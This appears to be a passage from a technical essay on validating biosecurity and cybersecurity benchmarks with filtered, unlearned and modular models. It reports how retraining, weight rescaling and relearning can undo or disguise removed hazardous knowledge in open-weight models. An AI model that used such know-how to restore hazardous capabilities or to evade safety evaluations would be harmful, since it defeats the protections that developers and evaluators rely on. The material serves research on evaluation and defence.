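- No question should require the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove. Otherwise a drop on the harmless set is intended, and subtracting it makes a good benchmark look worse.
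- The unmodified model should score well above chance, so that its score has room to fall.
- Ideally, the harmless and hazardous texts should depend on many of the same weights. This is evidence that the two subjects are close together inside the model as well as in a textbook.

No automatic check can establish the first criterion. For instance, somebody has to decide whether a general virology question counts as harmless.

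#### Four kinds of unlearned model

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. TRIAGE, their evaluation framework, measures how much unlearning changed each model's handling of hazardous text, neighbouring harmless text and general text. For every weight, it calculates how strongly the model's loss on a text depends on that weight, using the average squared gradient. It puts these values into one long list *F* and compares the lists before and after unlearning:

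shift = 100% × ‖*F*(before) − *F*(after)‖ / ‖*F*(before)‖

The framework then assigns each unlearned model to the first of four classes that fits:

- No-op: the shift is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
- Globally destructive: the shift on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts.
- Partially localised: the shift is larger on hazardous text than on neighbouring text.
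- Collateral dominant: the shift on neighbouring text is at least as large as on hazardous text.

The same method can fall into different classes on different models. RMU was partially localised on two Llama models, a no-op on Qwen3-32B, and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. The Zephyr-7B result was close, with shifts of 22.6% on neighbouring text and 22.1% on hazardous text, and the uncertainty on each was larger than the difference between them.

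A tester can't determine from the classes whether the knowledge is gone. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge this, and they found almost no correlation (−0.13) between their measure of how well a method targets hazardous text and the corresponding measure from test scores. The test scores are more directly useful for validating a benchmark.

#### The widest gap came from a broken model

The table uses their full question counts for Llama-3.1-8B. It shows how many percentage points each score fell compared with a version of the model that unlearning had barely changed. The harmless biology questions are MMLU's college biology and virology sets, 310 questions in total.

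| Method | Class | WMDP biology | MMLU biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 16.9 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 24 |
| RMU | Partially localised | 36.8 | 3.5 | 18.3 | 24 |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU | Collateral dominant | 42.8 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 45.1 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 54 |

Gradient ascent cost the model most of its ability to answer other questions, with accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects falling from 65.7% to 26.8%. Judged by WMDP biology alone, it would still provide the best of the four low groups, because it has the widest gap and scores almost exactly at chance. After subtracting the drop on MMLU biology, only 9 points of its gap are specific to hazardous knowledge, compared with 33 for RMU. The main objection to RMU in biology is therefore suppression of knowledge rather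 than damage to other abilities.

Subtraction gives a negative hazard-specific drop for cybersecurity because all four methods lowered the MMLU score by more than the WMDP score. This is partly a floor effect. The model started at 44% on WMDP cybersecurity, so it could fall only 19 points before it reached chance. On MMLU computer security it started at 82% and could fall 57 points.

The comparison changes when each drop is measured as a share of the model's original above-chance score. RMU removed about 95% of that score on WMDP cybersecurity and 42% on MMLU computer security, which suggests that it did target the hazardous questions but also greatly reduced performance on harmless questions on related topics. A tester can avoid this disagreement between the two measures by choosing harmless questions on which the unmodified model scores about as well as it does on the hazard questions.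 The set should also be large. MMLU has only 100 computer security questions, so the 24-point drop is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction.

Doshi and Stickland found this kind of damage in 2024. When they used LLMU to remove WMDP biology from Llama, its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 8.07 to 5.17. The damage depended heavily on the method. On ordinary web text, Zephyr-7B's perplexity rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 with LLMU but only to 8.5 with RMU.

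Even with results from many models, a tester would still need the harmless questions to separate general ability from hazardous knowledge statistically. Kearns does something similar with a statistical model of benchmark scores in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, but unlearning can badly damage a language model without changing its size.

#### Damage can also hide suppression

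A broken model can pass the relearning test meant to detect suppressed knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained their unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. On Llama-3.1-8B, the RMU model's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 points, and the Adaptive-RMU model's by 30. The gradient ascent model didn't improve at all, and two other collapsed models gained at most about one point. A tester who admitted only models that fail to relearn would exclude RMU and accept the collapsed models.

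The opposite can happen too. A Zephyr-7B model unlearned with gradient ascent gained 16.5 points on the hazard questions after the same retraining. Its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, so Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that the training had partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. A tester who looked only at the hazard score could easily mistake this repair for the recovery of suppressed knowledge.

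The collapsed model was a poor choice for the low group under either interpretation. Once it could answer questions again, it got about 41% of the hazard questions right. Some of that knowledge may have come from the 50 documents, but much of it was probably already in the weights.

Relearning results therefore also need a harmless control. If the hazard and control scores both rise, the training has probably repaired the model's general ability. A rise in the hazard score alone suggests that the hazardous knowledge had been suppressed or that the model learned it during the training.

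### A low group that scores above chance

In a third invented example, capable models score 60% on four-option questions and the low group scores 40%. Guessing would give 25%. There are two simple explanations for the extra 15 points:

- The benchmark is at fault. One question in five contains a clue that gives away the answer, and the low group guesses on the rest.
- The low group is at fault. Its models know the answers to one question in five and guess on the rest.

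Both give 20% + 80%/4 = 40%, so the score can't distinguish them. Further tests can, because the two explanations predict different results:

| Further test (invented scores) | Clues give away answers | Models know answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show the options without the question | 40% | About 25% |
| Rewrite the options to remove the clues | 25% | 40% |
| Ask questions of the same style, with the same clues, about invented facts | 40% | 25% |

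The first test is the easiest to run but the least reliable, because a model that knows the subject may also score above 25% on it. Rewriting the options works only if the writers find all the clues. Some are easy to find, such as the fact that the longest option is correct in 46% of WMDP's biology questions, but others may be too subtle for a person to notice.

Questions about invented facts avoid both problems, since no model can know the answers. The same people should write them by the same process, so that they contain the same accidental clues. If the low group also scores 40% on these questions, the clues explain its whole score above chance.

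The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause is clues in the questions, the tester should remove the affected questions and keep the models. Both groups had been getting those questions right, so removing them raises the gap from 20 to 25 points. If the models know some of the answers, the tester should keep the questions and find a better low group. A group that knew none of the answers would score 25%, which would widen the gap to 35 points.

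Choosing the wrong repair does harm. A developer who deletes every question that the low group answers correctly might lose good questions about facts that slipped through a filter. Both problems can occur at once, so these tests are worth running even after finding some obvious clues.

### One corpus for the removal and the test

Circularity can make a benchmark pass even if the low group has none of these flaws. Suppose a developer removes a collection of papers from a model's training data, or uses them as the forget set, and the benchmark's questions come from the same papers. The modified model will probably do worse on the questions. That gap is evidence that the questions test the contents of those papers, but not that those contents would help anyone cause harm. A quiz about medieval coins would pass the same check if the developer had removed the right books on coins. Jha, Allouah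 and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found a similar effect with song lyrics and books. When they built the forget set from the passages they used for testing, unlearning almost completely stopped models from reproducing them. When they found the forget set by an ordinary text search of a large pretraining corpus, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by only 21% on average, compared with 23% for works that nobody had asked to remove. A forget set made from the test can therefore make removal look much more successful than one made without seeing the test.

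### Which verdicts survive

Each error pushes the verdict in a predictable direction:

| Error | Effect on the gap | Benchmark looks |
|---|---|---|
| Low group suppresses knowledge, and the test fails to draw it out | Stays wide | Better than it is |
| Low group suppresses knowledge, and the test draws it out | Shrinks | Worse than it is |
| Unlearning damaged general ability | Widens | Better than it is |
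| Low group leaves questions unanswered or avoids right answers | Widens | Better than it is |
| Same corpus defines the removal and the test | Widens | Better than it is |
| Unlearning had little effect, or the filter let material through | Shrinks | Worse than it is |
| Harmless control questions need the removed knowledge | Hazard-specific part shrinks | Worse than it is |

Clues that give away answers also shrink the gap, but that is a fair mark against the benchmark.

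A wide gap is still good evidence if all the errors a tester has reason to suspect would have made it smaller. This favours filtered models, because their most likely flaw is leftover knowledge, which shrinks the gap, and because filtering barely changed their general scores. Suppose a leaky filter raises the low group's score from 30% to 35%, and capable models score 60%. The tester measures a gap of 25 points instead of the true 30, which is a cautious error. The main exception is circularity, which can widen the gap for filtered models too.

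The same gap is weaker evidence with unlearned models, because several of their likely flaws widen it or keep it wide. To rely on the gap, a tester would need to show that it persists under stronger elicitation and that the models still do well on harmless questions of similar difficulty.

The lack of a score gap between the high and low groups doesn't show that a benchmark is bad unless the tester has independent evidence that the low group lacks the knowledge. In the experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou, ten of the 12 unlearning methods left Qwen3-32B's WMDP scores at or slightly above their original level. The RMU version scored 83.0% in biology, compared with 81.5% before unlearning. A tester who assumed that the unlearned model lacked the knowledge would conclude that WMDP can't distinguish capable models from incapable ones, even though both models were capable.

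Comparisons between benchmarks are especially unreliable when the low group might contain models whose knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. The benchmark with the wider gap between groups could just be worse at drawing out that knowledge. Ranking benchmarks by this gap is meaningful only if the tester has ruled out this explanation, or if stronger elicitation leaves the order unchanged.

Errors can also cancel out in a group's average and go unnoticed. Suppose a low group contains one suppressed model that scores 60% and one broken model that answers nothing and scores 0%. Their average is 30%, the same as for two ignorant models in the first example. When the group has only two or three models, the tester should look at each score separately.

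Suppressed models can still be used to test whether a benchmark detects stored knowledge. If relearning on unrelated material has shown that a model retains the knowledge, the benchmark should give it a high score. A low score would show that the benchmark fails to detect that knowledge. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B would therefore be a good test of premise 4, even though it doesn't belong in the low group.

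## What evidence would justify calling a model known-low

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores low on plain biology questions but high after training on ten harmless passages, so whether it is a low-capability model depends on the test. A tester can state the conditions under which a model's score stays low instead of giving the model a single label.

### Five claims about a low score

| The model scores low… | Test that supports the claim | Benchmark it suits |
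|---|---|---|
| on plain questions | Standard prompts in several formats, including written answers | What a model shows by default |
| under the best prompting | Worked examples, repeated attempts and a search for better prompts, scored on fresh questions | Help from a model that users can prompt but not train |
| after unrelated fine-tuning | Training on harmless text, or on some hazardous facts while testing others that don't follow from them | Stored knowledge |
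| after a stated amount of hazardous-domain training | Training on a named collection of texts, with scores reported throughout | Help from a model that users can fine-tune |
| with documents and tools | Open-book questions, and tasks with search and software | Practical tasks |

The claims generally get harder to support from top to bottom. However, training and documents are separate ways to supply missing knowledge, and a model may withstand one but not the other. If a benchmark concerns models that anyone can download, the tester should try both together. None of the Deep Ignorance models withstood that combination.

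The tester should set the threshold for "low" in advance, such as a never-taught model's score plus a stated margin.

A small test can easily miss a difference between the low model and its counterpart on harmless questions, so finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that they match. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. Filtering changed the models' loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, and the test showed that the true change was very unlikely to exceed 0.02 nats in either direction.

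### Slow learning depends on how the weights are written

Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a claim about hazardous-domain training needs to state the amount of training. It also needs to state the method, because the same model can learn quickly or slowly depending on how its weights are written.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) give the same output, but a small training step changes that output in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. A model with the second pair therefore learns about eight times as fast, although it contains the same knowledge.

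Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the public Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some weights without changing the models' answers, then trained each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The averages over three runs were:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
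|---|---|---|
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining once a tester allows for rescaling. The held-out scores support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling cut the filtered model's deficit from about 15 points to 6, and it is hard to tell from only three runs whether the remaining 6 are real. A fair comparison would also test both models at their fastest settings.

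The slowed unfiltered model was trained on the hazardous text, yet it ended up scoring slightly below the filtered model on held-out questions. If its developer had kept the training data secret, a tester could have mistaken it for a filtered model.

Rosati and colleagues also construct a mathematical example in which a model's internal activity contains no information about the answers, but a single training step restores the capability. So neither fast nor slow recovery shows whether a model already had the knowledge.

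### Resistance to retraining as a curve

Most studies test a model only before and after retraining. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) instead measure it along the way in *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing how well open models resist retraining. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and compute the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*

*t* is the training step and *T* is the last step. *S* is safety, which is one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and *C* is capability, the average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying *S* and *C* at each step prevents a model from getting a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, which makes sense only if Dahlgren and Muhamed also divided the integral by *T*.

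Tracking scores during training is useful because it distinguishes a model that stays low for 400 steps from one that recovers in 50, but the integral is a poor guide to which models belong in a low group. Of the 11 models tested, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made training data may explain this. A version of Llama 3 with the TAR defence scored lowest. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning that it answered only 8.3% of the hazard questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and its general ability had also collapsed.

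The test also used only 100 questions per benchmark. At that size, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so many of the differences in the ranking may be noise.

Very different models can also have the same integral. Suppose two models both score 60% on general tests throughout training. One answers 25% of hazard questions correctly for the first half of training and 65% for the second half. The other answers 45% correctly throughout. Both have an integral of 0.33 after division by *T*, although only the first ever scored low on hazard questions.

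A tester should publish a graph that plots hazard and general scores as separate curves against the amount of training text. The graph should also show the unmodified counterpart and, where one exists, a model never taught the hazardous material. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that let each model recover with the least text, which is fairer than using one setting for all models. A tester could add rescaling to that search and base the known-low claim on the fastest recovery found.

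The resulting claim might be that a model stayed below 30% for the first five million tokens of a named collection. If the tester checks the model only occasionally, the recovery point can only be given as a range. The protein study reports the range from the last checkpoint before recovery to the first one after it.

### Pairs that differ only in the hazardous material

Premise 3, that the two models are otherwise alike, is easiest to defend if a developer trains both from scratch with the same design, settings and amount of text. The main difficulty is choosing what replaces the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text. They also filled gaps in the weak filter's final training stage with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic drew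 the filtered set from a larger initial pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. A model probably learns slightly less from repeated text than from new text, and with a larger pool, the filtered model trains on harmless documents that its counterpart doesn't.

A control model trained without a harmless subject of similar size and difficulty, such as astronomy, would also be useful. If its score on a virology benchmark fell too, the cause would be the loss of scientific text in general.

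Several training runs of each kind are needed because two models trained on the same data can still score differently by chance. If such scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the developer trains *n* models of each kind, the standard error of the gap is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

With *s* = 1.5 points, this is 2.1 points for one model of each kind and 1.2 points for three of each. The tester also cannot estimate *s* from a single pair.

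Glarou and Jaggi used three fine-tuning runs per model, as did Rosati and colleagues. Those runs measure variation in the fine-tuning but not in the original training.

### Confining hazardous knowledge to a removable part

Training many large models from scratch is expensive. A developer could instead train one model so that the hazardous knowledge collects in a removable part. The full model would then join the high group, and the model without that part would join the low group.

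Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to predict the text better. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that lets chosen text update only the weights in chosen parts of the network. In language models, they added neurons, directed learning from the unwanted text towards them, and deleted them after training.

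Gradient routing was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with the aim of removing what it learned from stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. The paper attributes the stronger removal to "absorption", meaning that once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they help predict unlabelled forest stories too, so there is less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the topic. When every story was labelled, filtering held up best against retraining. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing did only about as well as RMU.

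Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen neurons initially damaged the model generally, raising its loss more on ordinary web text than on WMDP's biology papers. They trained it briefly on web text to repair the damage, then retrained it on two of the papers. Its loss was then 0.18 nats above the original model's on the biology papers and 0.03 above on web text. The model therefore gave the right next token about 17% less probability on the papers and 3% less on web text, so the removal was selective but left the model far from ignorant of virology.

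#### A stricter version

The Wikipedia model in *Beyond Data Filtering* had 254 million parameters and was trained with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the model learned to work without it. The remaining text, which could include mislabelled biology, trained the whole model.

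After its reserved part was removed, the model needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology text to predict such text as well as an ordinary model. A model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed the same amount. A model whose training data left out only the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and an RMU model needed 13 million.

The leakage tests used smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. The model learned about as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as much text. A data filter that missed the same tokens would have left all 144 million in the training data.

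#### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a method called GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM adds a separate small module to each layer of a model for every restricted subject. They trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

They compare models by how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

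compute ratio = (training at which the ordinary model reaches the tested model's loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model. Roland and colleagues measured this ratio before and after fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens from the removed subject. GRAM closely matched separately filtered models in both cases, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method. When they labelled only half the training data, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

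These ratios look high for missing knowledge. Even in an experiment with fully labelled children's stories, filtered models had a ratio of 0.65 on one removed topic. As in the medical studies, loss partly reflects how well a model predicts general language, so a tester would also need hazard questions to show that the reduced model has low hazard capability.

#### Why one run would suit this kind of validation

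The full and reduced models share starting weights, data and order of training, so much of the random variation between runs would cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Three training runs would provide three matched pairs.

Modules would also allow a more demanding prediction. Scores on a virology benchmark should fall when the tester removes the virology module, but not when they remove the Lisp module. Because the modules are the same size, removing the Lisp module would control for the loss of parameters.

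Roland and colleagues found that they could gradually turn up a module to restore the capability without changing performance on the main training data. A tester could check whether the benchmark score rises as they turn the module up, which a two-group comparison cannot show.

However, in the 800-million-parameter experiment, restricted text also updated the shared part of the network about half the time, so some hazardous facts may remain there after the module is removed. I would want to compare the reduced models with at least one model trained on filtered data, to check that they score no higher and recover hazardous knowledge no faster.

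### Why the public pairs are too weak for frontier benchmarks

O'Brien and colleagues stopped at a score of about 50% on WMDP biology for the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. They also skipped instruction training, because the models didn't need it to answer single questions. They didn't intend the models to work as fluent chatbots or as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

Current frontier models are much more capable. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release model that outscored every human expert on its question-based biology tests. The model also did well on longer computer-based tasks, including protein design, though SecureBio calls those results less conclusive.

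A long task can hide a real difference between weak models. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model must get every one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the chance per step raised to the tenth power:

| Invented pair | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, unfiltered | 60% | 0.6% |
| Weak, filtered | 50% | 0.1% |
| Strong, unfiltered | 95% | 60% |
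| Strong, filtered | 80% | 11% |

On 100 such tasks, both weak models would probably score zero or one, so the tester would learn almost nothing about the benchmark, even though the unfiltered model has more knowledge. The strong pair's scores would differ by almost 50 points. For a benchmark of long laboratory or cyber tasks, the developer therefore needs a pair whose unfiltered model can complete many of the tasks.

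No public pair of language models larger than Deep Ignorance's appears to have come out in 2026. Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion for Deep Ignorance, and did only one training run at each of their two largest sizes. They also used much less text, about 20 tokens per parameter at the 800-million-parameter size, compared with 80 for Deep Ignorance.

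Roland and colleagues found that filtering had a bigger effect on their larger models, as the other studies did, but they haven't tested whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

Both models in a frontier pair would also need the same instruction and agent training. Rathi and Radford found that developers can still align token-filtered models on the excluded subject, so filtering doesn't necessarily prevent this later training. Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation their modules create.

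### What a benchmark author could claim today

Suppose an author has written 600 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology from sources outside WMDP and its forget set. They test the unfiltered and strong-filter Deep Ignorance models and get these invented results:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, closed-book | 46% | 30% |
| 600 harmless biology questions | 50% | 48% |
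| Hazard questions with the source text | 81% | 80% |
| Same style of question about invented facts | 29% | 29% |

The hazard gap is 16 points, or 14 after subtracting the gap on harmless biology. With this many questions, the sampling error on the 14 points is about 8 points in either direction. The filtered model also scores about as well on real hazard questions as on invented ones, so clues in the answer options could explain nearly all of its score above 25%.

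The author could write:

> "An unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 46% on our closed-book questions. A similar model, trained without most of the relevant text, scored 30%. The two models scored about the same when we asked about harmless biology and when we supplied the source text. This is evidence that our questions measure knowledge learned from such text, in models of this ability. We tested one model of each kind."

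These results support only the claim that the filtered model is low on plain questions. To add "after unrelated fine-tuning", the author should repeat the Wikipedia training from Deep Ignorance and test both models on the new questions, because a result on WMDP may not carry over to them. A claim about prompting would need a separate search over prompts, since worked examples raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP. After hazardous-domain training, the author could at most call the filtered model "lower than its counterpart after the stated amount", and would need to include the curve as evidence. The model can't be called low when it has access to documents, because its open-book score was 80%.

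This comparison does not connect the answers to practical help, so it does not justify writing that the benchmark "measures the ability to help build a biological weapon". It also does not justify calling the benchmark "validated for frontier models".

If the benchmark also includes long laboratory tasks and both models score zero on them, the accurate conclusion is that the models were too weak to test that part of the benchmark.
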